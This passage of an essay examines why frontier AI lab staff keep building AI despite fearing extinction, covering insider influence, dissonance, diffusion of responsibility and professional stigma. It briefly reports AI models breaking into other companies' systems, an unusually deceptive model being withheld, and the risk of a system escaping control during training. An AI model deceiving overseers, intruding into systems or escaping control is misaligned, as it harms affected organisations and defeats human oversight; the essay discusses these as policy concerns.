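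Better access can't make up for the lack of reliable tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control. An auditor can check whether a company kept a clear promise, but has much less evidence for judging the company's claim that a model is safe.

### Why the pace is harder to change

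In October, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin published nine criticisms of Anthropic, and Amodei replied with a list of things the company had done for safety at a cost to its business. Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange. Amodei's examples include support for SB 53, strict filters against biological weapons, the dispute with the Pentagon, a refusal to sell to Chinese companies and the delay of a model called Mythos. Only the delay clearly held back Anthropic's own models.

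Several of Calvin's criticisms are about speed. Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, has signed deals for $500 billion of computing power and spends heavily on accelerating AI research. It also gave up its promise to pause. Amodei answered that the chips, the deals and the research spending were ordinary business that predated the industry's call for pacing, and that dropping the promise gave the company flexibility it needed.

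The two lists fit the other cases. Leaving one contract or letting former employees speak freely does a large company little harm, and staff can point to the exact clause they object to. Slowing down puts the whole business at risk and helps competitors. OpenAI's Superalignment team failed even though it asked the company only to give up some chips, not to slow down.

There are exceptions in both directions. In 2026, Google's staff lost a dispute over a specific use, and OpenAI's economists lost one over disclosure. But OpenAI paused some training twice that year, and Cotra notes that Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. Those slowdowns followed a series of incidents, which probably did more to cause them than persuasion did, though safety staff may have helped managers recognise the danger and decide how to respond.

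Insiders may have rarely changed the pace of AI development partly because they have rarely asked labs to slow down. Even the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for help from the US government, not for a slowdown by the labs. Nobody knows how often insiders have tried to slow a lab in private. With so few requests, one more could change their success rate a lot. If insiders had won three of eight requests about specific uses and lost their only request for a slowdown, their success rates would be 38% and 0%, but winning a second slowdown request would raise the 0% to 50%.

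### A lab without its safety staff

Measuring what safety staff achieve would require comparing a lab with the same lab without them, which is impossible. Comparing different companies doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a lab with a large safety team has four serious incidents in a year and a lab with a small team has six. If the first lab would have had only four anyway because its managers are cautious, the large team prevented none. If it would have had twelve because it runs riskier experiments, the team prevented eight.

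Comparing one company over time isn't much better. OpenAI lost the leaders of its Superalignment team in 2024, and its models broke into other companies' systems in 2026. It's hard to tell whether the departures contributed to the break-ins, because the models had also become far more capable and many other people at OpenAI worked on safety.

The public record is a biased sample of what insiders do. Outsiders hear about open letters and resignations, but seldom about a flaw that someone fixed before release or a reckless plan that nobody proposed because the safety team would have objected. This makes insiders look less effective than they are. But outsiders also don't hear about most of the objections that managers ignored, which has the opposite effect.

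Anthropic's fourth incident comes unusually close to a fair comparison of what the company finds with and without METR's involvement. Anthropic missed the incident in its first search, then found it a few weeks later while preparing records for METR. The company and the records were the same both times, so METR's involvement probably led to the discovery, though Anthropic might have found the incident later anyway.

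Labs could produce more evidence like this by keeping dated records of every safety objection, what managers decided and what happened next. They could also randomly choose which minor changes get an extra safety review, then compare the number of faults in changes with and without it. Randomly withholding a review from a model that might be dangerous would be irresponsible, so the best method for measuring insiders' influence can't be used for the most important decisions.

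## Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Nobody has measured how much insiders achieve, so researchers who stay to make AI safer rely largely on their own judgement, which leaves room for wishful thinking. Perhaps they believe their reasons and would leave if those reasons stopped being true. Or perhaps they stay for the pay or the pleasure of the work and have found a more respectable justification, possibly without noticing. Talk of extinction could also be a way to sell AI.

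A researcher can be partly sincere and partly looking for an excuse. One test is to ask what she would do if her stated reason disappeared. Suppose she says she keeps building AI only because China is building it too. If China verifiably stopped and she carried on, something else was motivating her, even if she believed what she said.

### Fear as a sales pitch

Phillips (2026) argues that AI companies sell a story as well as a product, and contrasts them with Ford, whose chief executive doesn't launch a pickup truck by boasting about how deadly it will make the roads. A tool that makes life slightly easier isn't worth a trillion dollars, Phillips argues, but a company that could end the world sounds as if it controls the future. Phillips adds that investors can ignore the danger because their losses won't matter if the world ends. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance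 of enormous profits can therefore invest as if the profits were certain.

The timing of the latest warnings encouraged suspicion. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) points out that Jacob Coxon resigned while Anthropic was preparing for a major stock market listing. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* quotes a letter to the British prime minister that mentions claims of "marketing hype" before the listing, though the letter's author wanted governments to step in either way.

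In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 article in Prospect magazine, Ball argues that the industry has spent years promoting a myth of super-smart men whose creations are beyond most people's understanding, along with a story in which technical progress is inevitable. He thinks it has done this so well that the men "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation caused such a panic, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking had given similar warnings years earlier. He is dismayed that so few journalists asked where the claims came from, and blames a habit of assuming that the people who make a technology know best.

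Ball is therefore not accusing Coxon or Hubinger of lying. He objects to the framing more than to the numbers because, in his view, anyone who argues about whether the risk is 10% or 1% has already accepted the industry's picture of what AI is. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) similarly calls the danger a speculative hypothesis that a financial bubble has amplified. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces the idea to "particular corridors of power" and says there is little scientific consensus behind it. There is no consensus, but the AI Impacts surveys found that many researchers, including academics with no lab to promote, take the risk of extinction seriously.

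### What marketing can't explain

Coxon probably wasn't voicing his fears to promote AI companies. He resigned before his Anthropic shares vested, whereas someone trying to profit from the listing would have waited. He also suggested a temporary ban on improving AI, which was unlikely to raise the price of his OpenAI shares. In his thread, he denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. A marketer would say the same, but Coxon added that many executives and senior researchers express their fears in private and tone them down for the press. Jasmine Sun's off-the-record interviews support him, because researchers admitted their fears to her when they had no publicity to gain.

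The warnings are also older than the companies. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalls that before Altman and Musk founded OpenAI, Yudkowsky and Soares told them the plan seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. It also points out that labs often play the risk down. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but in his 2023 testimony to Congress he left that threat out and listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity. He signed a public statement about extinction the same year, so he wasn't hiding the idea, but if he thought it attracted money, he would surely have raised it before Congress. The companies can still use an old and sincere warning to sell their products, so this evidence doesn't clear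 them completely.

Such warnings can also be expensive. A company whose head of alignment science has put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% would struggle to convince a court that it hadn't foreseen any harm. Politicians may respond with a ban, as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. If talk of extinction raised Anthropic's valuation by 5% but added more than about 4.8 percentage points to the chance of a ban that wiped it out, the company would lose on average. Milder rules might help it, though, if large labs could afford to comply and small ones couldn't.

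Marketing may therefore explain some of what companies publish, but it does not explain well what their employees privately fear. If those employees really are afraid, their decision to keep building AI still needs an explanation.

### Cognitive dissonance and the $20 lie

The psychologist Leon Festinger thought that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs and actions clash, and that they relieve this cognitive dissonance by changing whichever is easiest to change. Someone who builds AI and thinks it could kill everyone could quit, decide that the danger is small, or adopt a belief that reconciles the two, such as that somebody worse would build it if they didn't.

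Festinger and J. Merrill Carlsmith published the best-known test of this theory in 1959. Students at Stanford spent an hour on very dull tasks, first loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, then turning 48 pegs a quarter-turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of them $1, and others $20 (more than $200 in today's money), to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. A control group told no lie. Afterwards, all the students rated the experiment on scales from −5 to 5. The table gives the averages for 20 students in each group.

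| Group | How enjoyable the tasks were | Willingness to do a similar experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No lie | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| Lied for $1 | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

Festinger and Carlsmith concluded that the students who got $20 could tell themselves they had lied for the money. Those who got $1 had no such excuse, so they came to believe that the tasks had been fairly enjoyable.

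This makes it hard to explain lab researchers by both their pay and their dissonance. They are paid so well that they more closely resemble the students who got $20 and had no need to fool themselves. Dissonance should be strongest in people who think of themselves as serving humanity and couldn't accept money as their reason for staying.

Bengio describes something like this in himself. For years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that other people would fix it in time. He calls this "motivated reasoning", and writes that when ChatGPT came out, "the cognitive dissonance became too much". People who change their minds can judge their earlier selves too harshly, but few scientists of his standing have admitted as much. His experience doesn't closely match Hubinger's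 or Marks's, because he relieved his discomfort by doubting the danger, which they openly acknowledge. If they are rationalising, they must be doing it by finding extra reasons to build AI.

Psychologists have also come to doubt the experiments. In 1967 Daryl Bem argued that the students might have inferred their attitudes from their own behaviour, as an onlooker would, without feeling any discomfort. In 2024 David Vaidis and colleagues reported a much larger test of a related experiment, in which 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories wrote essays. The theory predicts that people who argue against their own views will change them more if they feel free to refuse than if they feel they have no choice, but the study found no significant difference. Both groups did end up closer to the position they had argued for than people who wrote a neutral essay. Arguing for a position may therefore be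 enough to make people believe it more, and researchers who often explain to outsiders why they keep building AI may gradually persuade themselves.

### Many listeners and many hands

Large organisations can also weaken each person's sense of duty. In an experiment that John Darley and Bibb Latané published in 1968, students in New York sat in separate rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. Then one of the other speakers, whose voice was actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% when they thought there was one other listener and to 31% when they thought there were four. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility. Many of the students who didn't go for help had trembling hands and seemed more upset than those who did.

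A victim isn't necessarily worse off with more listeners. If five people each have an independent 31% chance of acting, the chance that at least one of them acts is about 84%, almost the same as with a single listener. But one person can rarely stop a lab. If stopping one took at least three of the five, the chance that enough of them would act is about 18%, compared with 97% if each were as likely to act as a lone listener.

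Lab employees help to create the danger they fear, unlike Darley and Latané's students, who did not cause the emergency. Their situation is closer to what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson thought individuals could still be responsible for their own part.

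Interviews with people who work on AI show a similar loss of responsibility. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, report 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. Simon, who sold AI tools for customer service, described people building "bits on bits on bits on bits" until nobody was fully accountable for the whole. Participants most often blamed the data for harms such as bias, and they consistently left choices between conflicting values to other people and institutions. However, Manish, a developer, thought his peers had no right to blame the data. Erik blocked a government project to automate scholarship decisions, which his own company could have taken on, because he thought it was a very bad idea.

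David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus found much the same in a 2023 study based on interviews with 27 AI engineers. AI products combine many existing pieces of software, and the engineers often assumed that considering harm was the job of whoever came before or after them in the supply chain.

These studies are only indirect evidence about frontier labs. Anthis and colleagues recruited people through LinkedIn events, and they describe only one of the interviewees they quote as a researcher at a leading lab. Most of the harms discussed were also far smaller than extinction, and responsibility for something like a biased chatbot may be easier to pass on.

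### Bandura's eight mechanisms

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the ways people avoid blaming themselves for acts that breach their own standards. He described eight, and people in AI have said things that resemble each one. The closest to dehumanisation is a remark Jasmine Sun heard from a man at a conference workshop, about "the monkeys" still running the show. She explained that he considered superintelligent AIs more deserving of a future than humans (Qureshi, 2026, *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*).

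| Mechanism | How it works | Example | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Presenting the act as serving a good cause | Amodei: not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers" | Close, though he may be right |
| Euphemistic labelling | Using mild words for something harmful | OpenAI's head of safety systems: an unusually deceptive model "didn't quite meet the bar" | Loose, because OpenAI withheld the model |
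| Advantageous comparison | Pointing to something worse | Marks: labs fear "less responsible" competitors | Loose, because he was explaining what companies do |
| Displacement of responsibility | Treating someone else as having decided | Musk: "it's happening whether I do it or not" | Loose, because nobody ordered him to build |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreading the blame among many people | Simon: nobody has full accountability | Close, but he sold customer service tools |
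| Distorting the consequences | Ignoring or minimising the harm | Bengio's former belief that catastrophic risks were remote | Close, by his own account |
| Dehumanisation | Seeing the victims as less than human | The remark about "the monkeys" | Loose, because he belongs to the species too and may not build AI |
| Attribution of blame | Blaming the victims, or claiming that others forced the act | An Anthropic executive: no point in promising to pause "if competitors are blazing ahead" | Loose, because most potential victims don't compete with Anthropic |

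Only three of Bandura's eight mechanisms fit closely, and a close fit doesn't show that the speaker is wrong. An army surgeon who says an amputation is necessary is also appealing to a good cause. Bandura's theory applies to acts that breach a person's own standards, and people disagree about whether building AI does so. Two of the eight mechanisms are softening the language and minimising the harm, and Hubinger does the opposite of both by saying "AI could kill all humans".

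### Fatalism and strain

The fatalism that Coxon saw in his colleagues doesn't fit well with rationalisation either. According to the TIME interview that The Bhutanese reprinted, people kept working even if they thought there was "a decent chance the whole thing just spirals out of control". A good rationalisation should be more comforting than that. These people sound more like the students with trembling hands, who were upset but did nothing.

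Other colleagues may not have needed to rationalise their work. Coxon told TIME that some people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed the stakes and others worked there "just for money". But he also said that fear of leaks made it hard to talk candidly there, so he may not have known what they thought. He said that he, too, had needed time to absorb the danger emotionally. Someone can sincerely put the risk at 10% and still not feel it, just as smokers can know the odds of lung cancer and keep smoking.

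Some staff have expressed doubts without offering any justification. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes a post that Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research, wrote hours before Coxon resigned. Clark wondered for the first time whether things were moving too fast, but wasn't sure. Coxon later told the BBC that people still at the labs were "genuinely frightened", according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

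In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK's AI Security Institute had taken leave or sought counselling for mental health reasons, according to the Korean newspaper Electronic Times (2026). Four people familiar with the matter blamed the intense testing before each new release and the speed at which AI was improving and spreading. The institute tests frontier models but doesn't build them, so these cases are poor evidence that builders have a guilty conscience.

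Overwork could cause much of the distress inside the labs. TechSpot, citing the BBC, reports that some OpenAI and Anthropic employees work more than 90 hours a week during major development pushes, which can last weeks.

Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, told the 80,000 Hours podcast about a survey of people working on global problems such as extinction risk and animal welfare. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question; 59% reported burnout, 56% reported guilt, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving because of the strain. The guilt may be about resting rather than a sign that moral disengagement had failed, since most of these people are trying to reduce the danger. The podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, spoke of feeling that every evening of board games was time not spent preventing a catastrophe.

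Rodriguez also said she used to think she worked hard purely to do good, but realized on reflection that she also wanted people to admire her for it. Greenberg added that feeling you have special knowledge about the fate of the world is very attractive. That feeling could lead people to believe sincerely in the danger, and to enjoy being close to it, without any plan to sell anything.

### What would tell the explanations apart

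People's real motives don't make AI more or less dangerous. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that guests who disagreed about extinction mostly differed over forecasts and over what causes what, and seldom over current facts. Evidence can eventually test a forecast, whoever makes it, but until then forecasts leave more room for wishful thinking than facts anyone can look up. Koçak and colleagues also warn that people's public statements may not match their private reasoning.

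People who leave have motives too. Coxon gave up shares and Bengio changed the direction of his career, so if Festinger was right, they need to believe they chose correctly more than well-paid lab staff do. Leaving may simply have replaced one set of convenient beliefs with another for Zarkesh too.

No study seems to have tested frontier-lab staff for dissonance, diffusion of responsibility or moral disengagement. The best available test is what people do when their reason for staying disappears. Rotblat passed it when he left Los Alamos after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause could have been a similar test, but outsiders don't know which employees had stayed because of that promise.

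Researchers could make their stated reasons easier to test by naming in advance what would make them quit. As an invented example, suppose half of those who give a particular reason for staying really depend on it, and the reason then disappears. If 60% of that half quit within a year, compared with 5% of the others, then 92% of the people who quit would have depended on the reason they gave, compared with 30% of those who stayed. Resigning is stronger evidence about one person than staying is, because some sincere people would find a better reason to stay or be unable to afford to leave.

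An outside group could collect sealed statements in which lab staff name events that would make them quit, then open the statements when one of those events happens. It could also check whether resignations cluster just after shares vest, which would suggest that money had been keeping people there. Someone who stayed after an event they had named could explain why, and readers could compare that reason with the one they gave earlier.

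## Could building superintelligence become professionally shameful?

A researcher who says in advance what would make her quit has set a standard that only she has to keep. If her colleagues shared that standard, she would also lose their respect by breaking it. Professional stigma is this loss of peers' respect because of one's work. People who build frontier AI while fearing it could cause extinction have faced little stigma so far, partly because the reasons they give for continuing also protect them from blame.

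A norm is a group's shared standard of proper conduct, and stigma is one way of enforcing it. Stigma can exist without any rule. Scientists may lawfully take money from tobacco companies, for example, but the journal *PLOS Medicine* won't publish research that those companies fund. A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it, just as surgeons don't consider killing a patient to save other people with the organs. Laws differ from stigma because a court can punish someone even if all their friends admire what they did. A company rule binds only that company's staff, and its managers can rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

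### How a norm spreads

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the life of a norm into three stages. First, a few campaigners persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong. For example, Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman who had seen the wounded at the Battle of Solferino in 1859, persuaded others that armies should spare medical staff. If enough people accept the norm, it spreads rapidly, because others want to belong, be respected and think well of themselves. Finally, people internalise the norm and stop debating it.

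Finnemore and Sikkink's main example is women's suffrage. Twenty countries adopted it between 1848, when the American campaign began, and 1930. About 48 more did so in the next twenty years, nearly ten times the earlier rate. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely spreads quickly among governments until about a third have adopted it. Nobody has shown that the same threshold applies to professions, and many norms never reach it.

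It also matters who adopts a norm. France and Britain had made landmines, so their support for a ban in 1997 counted for more than support from a country that had none to give up. The equivalent in AI would be support from senior researchers at the leading labs.

The nuclear taboo shows that a norm can grow against the wishes of powerful governments. Tannenwald (2005) found in *Stigmatizing the Bomb* that the atomic bomb carried no particular stigma in 1945, when about 86% of Americans surveyed approved of its use on Japan. In the 1950s, senior American officials expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles accepted the "ultimate inevitability" that smaller, battlefield nuclear weapons would become ordinary. He was wrong, which is a reason to be wary when powerful people call a technology's future inevitable.

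Tannenwald describes four ways in which the taboo against using nuclear weapons grew. Campaigners and the United Nations pressed governments. The Soviet Union attacked the legitimacy of a weapon that gave America an advantage, and supported a 1950 petition that 500 million people signed. Individual leaders held back, including President Truman, who kept the bombs under civilian control. And each year without nuclear war made using the weapons harder to justify. People also had to create the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, though it seems natural today. A UN commission took an important step in 1948 when it defined "weapons of mass destruction" as a separate category.

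The taboo against using nuclear weapons first doesn't stop the nuclear powers from building them. A physicist could spend a career designing warheads and remain respectable. A similar taboo on AI might let a lab build a superintelligence as long as nobody released it, which would be little protection against a system that could escape during training. Campaigners against nuclear weapons could also point to Hiroshima, whereas people who fear extinction from AI need the norm before a comparable disaster happens.

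### What stigma needs

Peers can shame someone for an act only if they recognise it, agree that it is wrong, and are willing to penalise the person, for example by refusing to collaborate. Even then, someone with no other respectable work to move to may put up with the shame.

Let a be the chance that a peer recognises the act, d the share of peers who think it wrong, and v the chance that a peer who disapproves does something about it. Let L be the cost to the person of being shunned by everyone in the field, and G what they would give up by moving to the next best job. On average, stigma is enough to make them move when

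a × d × v × L > G.

Suppose a researcher would pay $1 million a year to avoid being shunned by everyone. If a is 0.8, d is 0.5 and v is 0.25, stigma costs her $100,000 a year. She would stay at the lab if it paid her $500,000 more than anyone else would. Even if every peer who disapproved acted on it (v = 1), the cost would rise only to $400,000, and she would still stay. But if a respected institute then offered her $200,000 more than her next best job, the lab would be paying only $300,000 more than the institute. That is less than the stigma would cost her, so she would leave. The lab could raise her pay to keep her, though that would at least make the work more expensive.

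Some people have respectable alternatives. Jasmine Sun told 80,000 Hours that technical safety research has funding, a professional community and high status among researchers, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton are warning about AI's dangers. She worries more about independent policy work and journalism, which pay worse and have less of a community. Much of the best-paid safety research is at the labs, so a stigma on any lab job would deter people from some of the most attractive alternatives.

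### What each reason does to blame

Peers find it hard to blame a researcher for work that somebody else would have done anyway, because they can't easily say what harm the researcher did. Stigma can weaken this excuse, because each qualified person who refuses leaves the lab with fewer replacements. The excuse is therefore strongest before a norm against the work has spread, which is when people most need to reject the excuse if the norm is to spread.

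Researchers who say they work at a lab to make AI safer can get credit for a job that might otherwise bring blame. They look as if they are doing an unpleasant duty, while those who leave may look as if they care more about avoiding guilt. In *Good people refuse to do bad things*, a blog post, the software engineer Antonin (2026) tells people who give this reason to "show me what you changed". The demand is fair, although confidentiality keeps some researchers from answering it. But Antonin goes too far in concluding that insiders never changed the labs, since they have changed what labs disclose and who may use their models.

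The national security argument makes refusing to build superintelligence look disloyal. Colleagues may hesitate to shun someone who says she is protecting her country, and may even shun the person who leaves. Builders can also seek approval from officials and generals, who might praise work that other scientists condemn.

The expected-value argument presents building superintelligence as a benefit. Bostrom compares it to a dangerous operation in which the builder is the surgeon and the people causing delay are the ones who must justify themselves. Those who accept this argument would feel no shame, however high the risk, as long as the expected benefits still outweighed the expected harms.

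A researcher who says that today's models are safe enough, but that she would refuse to build a dangerous one, already agrees that building some models would be wrong and disputes only when the work becomes shameful. Her colleagues can hold her to her word, as long as she has said clearly which models she would refuse to build.

Even if each excuse persuades only a minority of peers, together they can keep most peers from blaming the builder. Suppose each of these five excuses persuades 40% of peers, independently of the others. Only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, would accept none of them and blame the builder. If events discredited two of the excuses, that share would rise to 0.6³, or about 22%. In reality, people who accept one excuse are probably more likely to accept another, which would make both shares higher.

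| Reason | What could remove it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else would do it | A shortage of qualified replacements, or a halt that covers every lab | Little, for people who are hard to replace |
| Influence from inside | Records showing that managers ignored most safety objections | The hope that the next objection will succeed |
| National security | A verified agreement with China | Fear of other countries, or of cheating |
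| The benefits outweigh the risk | Cures from AI that people can control, or proof that a delay would cut the risk | Disagreement about how much future generations matter |
| There is still time | A model that crosses a threshold fixed in advance | Arguments about whether the test was right |

New facts may not be enough to make researchers stop. Most of Joseph Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos stayed after the German threat had gone. The facts in the table may also fail to move people who work for money or out of curiosity, but those motives don't justify the work, so shame could affect these people more if their peers knew their motives.

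### Signs for and against in 2025 and 2026

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). Its supporters include Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories, then more than 50,000, as the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety.

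The statement helps a norm emerge by naming an act and saying when it would be acceptable. But it calls for a law, and it doesn't say how anyone should treat people already building superintelligence. The peers whose opinion would matter most are current researchers at leading labs, and none of the prominent supporters Hardin names is one.

The institute also commissioned a poll of Americans, in which 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because some of the 95% may be undecided or want a race with rules.

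Opposition has since widened. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a pledge from online creators who claim more than 300 million subscribers, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements.

Some critics now blame builders personally. Antonin writes that people who ignore their responsibility and collect their pay shouldn't consider themselves contributors to humankind. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport says readers should be angry at the labs' behaviour and welcomes a call to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products. Newport is a computer scientist who doubts that today's kind of AI agent can become superintelligent, so people can condemn the labs without sharing their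 fears.

Public hostility may not turn into professional stigma, though. Sun told 80,000 Hours that many of AI's new opponents mainly object to a few rich companies gaining power over everyone else. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, had predicted that lost jobs, lost purpose and fear of extinction could produce a movement that stigmatised AI researchers. A movement with so many grievances might not distinguish a person building superintelligence from one improving a hospital scheduling tool. It may also have little effect on researchers whose friends all work in AI. Attacks on Sam Altman's home could also make researchers unite against their critics.

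In much of Silicon Valley, the stigma falls on people who urge caution. Sun has written that "doomer" is the lowest-status label a person can have there. She told 80,000 Hours that the word implies hostility to progress, and that those who use it compare worried people to peasants who would have blocked the Industrial Revolution. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and David Sacks have helped link it with left-wing identity politics, which makes it an effective insult in Washington too. Sun also describes "vice signalling", in which start-ups make a show of being reckless, as Cluely did with its slogan "Cheat on everything".

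Sun says "doomer" is mostly an insult among investors and start-ups, and matters less inside the labs, where many people are doomers themselves. The label still affects the labs by influencing what young people choose to work on before they get there. Independent writers are also taking jobs at the labs, which would be surprising if the stigma against working there were growing.

Even strong critics often decline to condemn researchers who stay at the frontier companies. Bengio urged researchers to leave but wrote that he wasn't passing judgement on those who remain. The 1,386 lab employees who have signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for government help without calling their own work wrong. There are good reasons for this restraint, since people are more likely to listen when they aren't under attack. But a norm can't put much pressure on researchers if its best-known supporters publicly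 decline to judge those who break it.

Colleagues' disapproval has begun to affect how lab leaders act in politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised, according to Curi. One OpenAI investor said that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. The evidence is mixed, because executives were also adapting to a political backlash. The researchers were also objecting to the company's politics, not to its attempt to build superintelligence.

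No one seems to have published a survey asking AI students or researchers whether they would refuse a job at a frontier lab, or would think less of a friend who took one. The nearest evidence comes from a 2019 survey of more than 500 machine-learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues. A majority strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but few strongly opposed work on military logistics. A new survey could include questions about specific kinds of frontier work and about what respondents think their classmates would say. If many people privately disapproved of the work but thought they were alone, publishing the results could help a norm against it spread.

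On this evidence, the norm is still emerging. It has campaigners and a text, but few people in the profession treat building frontier AI as shameful.

### Gene-edited babies and mirror life

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, to try to disable a gene that HIV normally needs to infect cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors could already safely prevent a father from infecting his children. The twins therefore faced the dangers of editing, including unintended changes elsewhere in their DNA, for very little benefit.

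Almost at once, more than 100 Chinese scientists signed a statement calling his experiment crazy, and the organisers of a gene-editing summit where he spoke that week called it irresponsible. His university dismissed him in January 2019. Two months later, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including two pioneers of CRISPR, called for a global moratorium on making gene-edited babies. At the end of the year, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

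Scientists could judge him so quickly because they had already discussed the act. In 2015 the organisers of an earlier summit had said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The 2025 statement on superintelligence sets nearly the same two conditions.

But the norm didn't prevent the births. He worked largely in secret. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans, and some tried to talk him out of them, but none raised a public alarm. Stigma may have encouraged the secrecy. The stigma may also be fading, since he returned to research after his release in 2022, and in 2025 the company Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

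Scientists acted on the risk of mirror life before anyone could create it. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, while DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

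In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Nobel laureates, described this danger in the journal *Science* and published a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought mirror bacteria were at least ten years away. They asked researchers not to try to create them, and funders not to pay for the work, unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. Some of the 38 were giving up their own research goals. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped.

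| Condition | Gene-edited babies | Mirror bacteria | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recognisable act | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Creating a mirror cell that can reproduce | Unclear, because each model is only somewhat more able than the last |
| Shared belief that it is wrong | Strong in 2018 | Strong for the final step, weaker for the steps before it | Weak among builders |
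| Peers willing to impose a cost | Yes | Probably, but nobody has tested them | Rarely |
| Respectable work to move to | Treating patients with edits their children can't inherit | Making single mirror molecules for drugs | Safety research and specialised AI, often for less money |

Agreement was easier in biology for reasons beyond the four conditions. Few people had built careers on either project, and no company's value depended on finishing it. No government feared losing a war because another country made mirror bacteria first. Gene editing had a further advantage. Finnemore and Sikkink note that norms tend to do well when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the link between act and harm is short. A scientist who edits an embryo affects one particular child, while an engineer who makes training more efficient is many steps away from any victim.

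As with mirror life, some of the warnings about AI come from experts in the field. Hinton and Bengio helped found modern AI and now warn about where it is going, so outsiders can't easily dismiss the warning as ignorance. But the mirror-life scientists spoke when the work was at an early stage and stopping meant giving up little, whereas Hinton and Bengio spoke after the industry had grown around their methods.

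Mirror life also shows that researchers can clearly identify the final act to avoid and still disagree about the steps leading to it. Biologists still disagree about mirror ribosomes, mirror versions of the machinery cells use to make proteins. These could help produce useful drugs, but they would also bring a mirror cell closer. AI researchers would face the same kind of tradeoff at almost every step towards superintelligence.

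### Shame for an act instead of a job

People would have to give up less to avoid a stigma on particular acts than to avoid one on working at a lab. In the earlier example, stigma cost the researcher $100,000 a year, far too little to make her leave a job that paid $500,000 more than the alternative. If refusing one project would cost her only a $50,000 bonus, the same stigma would be enough to make her refuse.

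The most promising candidate for professional shame is starting recursive self-improvement without outside checks. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which 22 organisations had signed by late September, asks governments to limit self-improvement until it can be done safely. It points out that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and proposes a common threshold that independent experts would verify. Developers would have to show that their most capable systems were safe, including those used only by their own staff.

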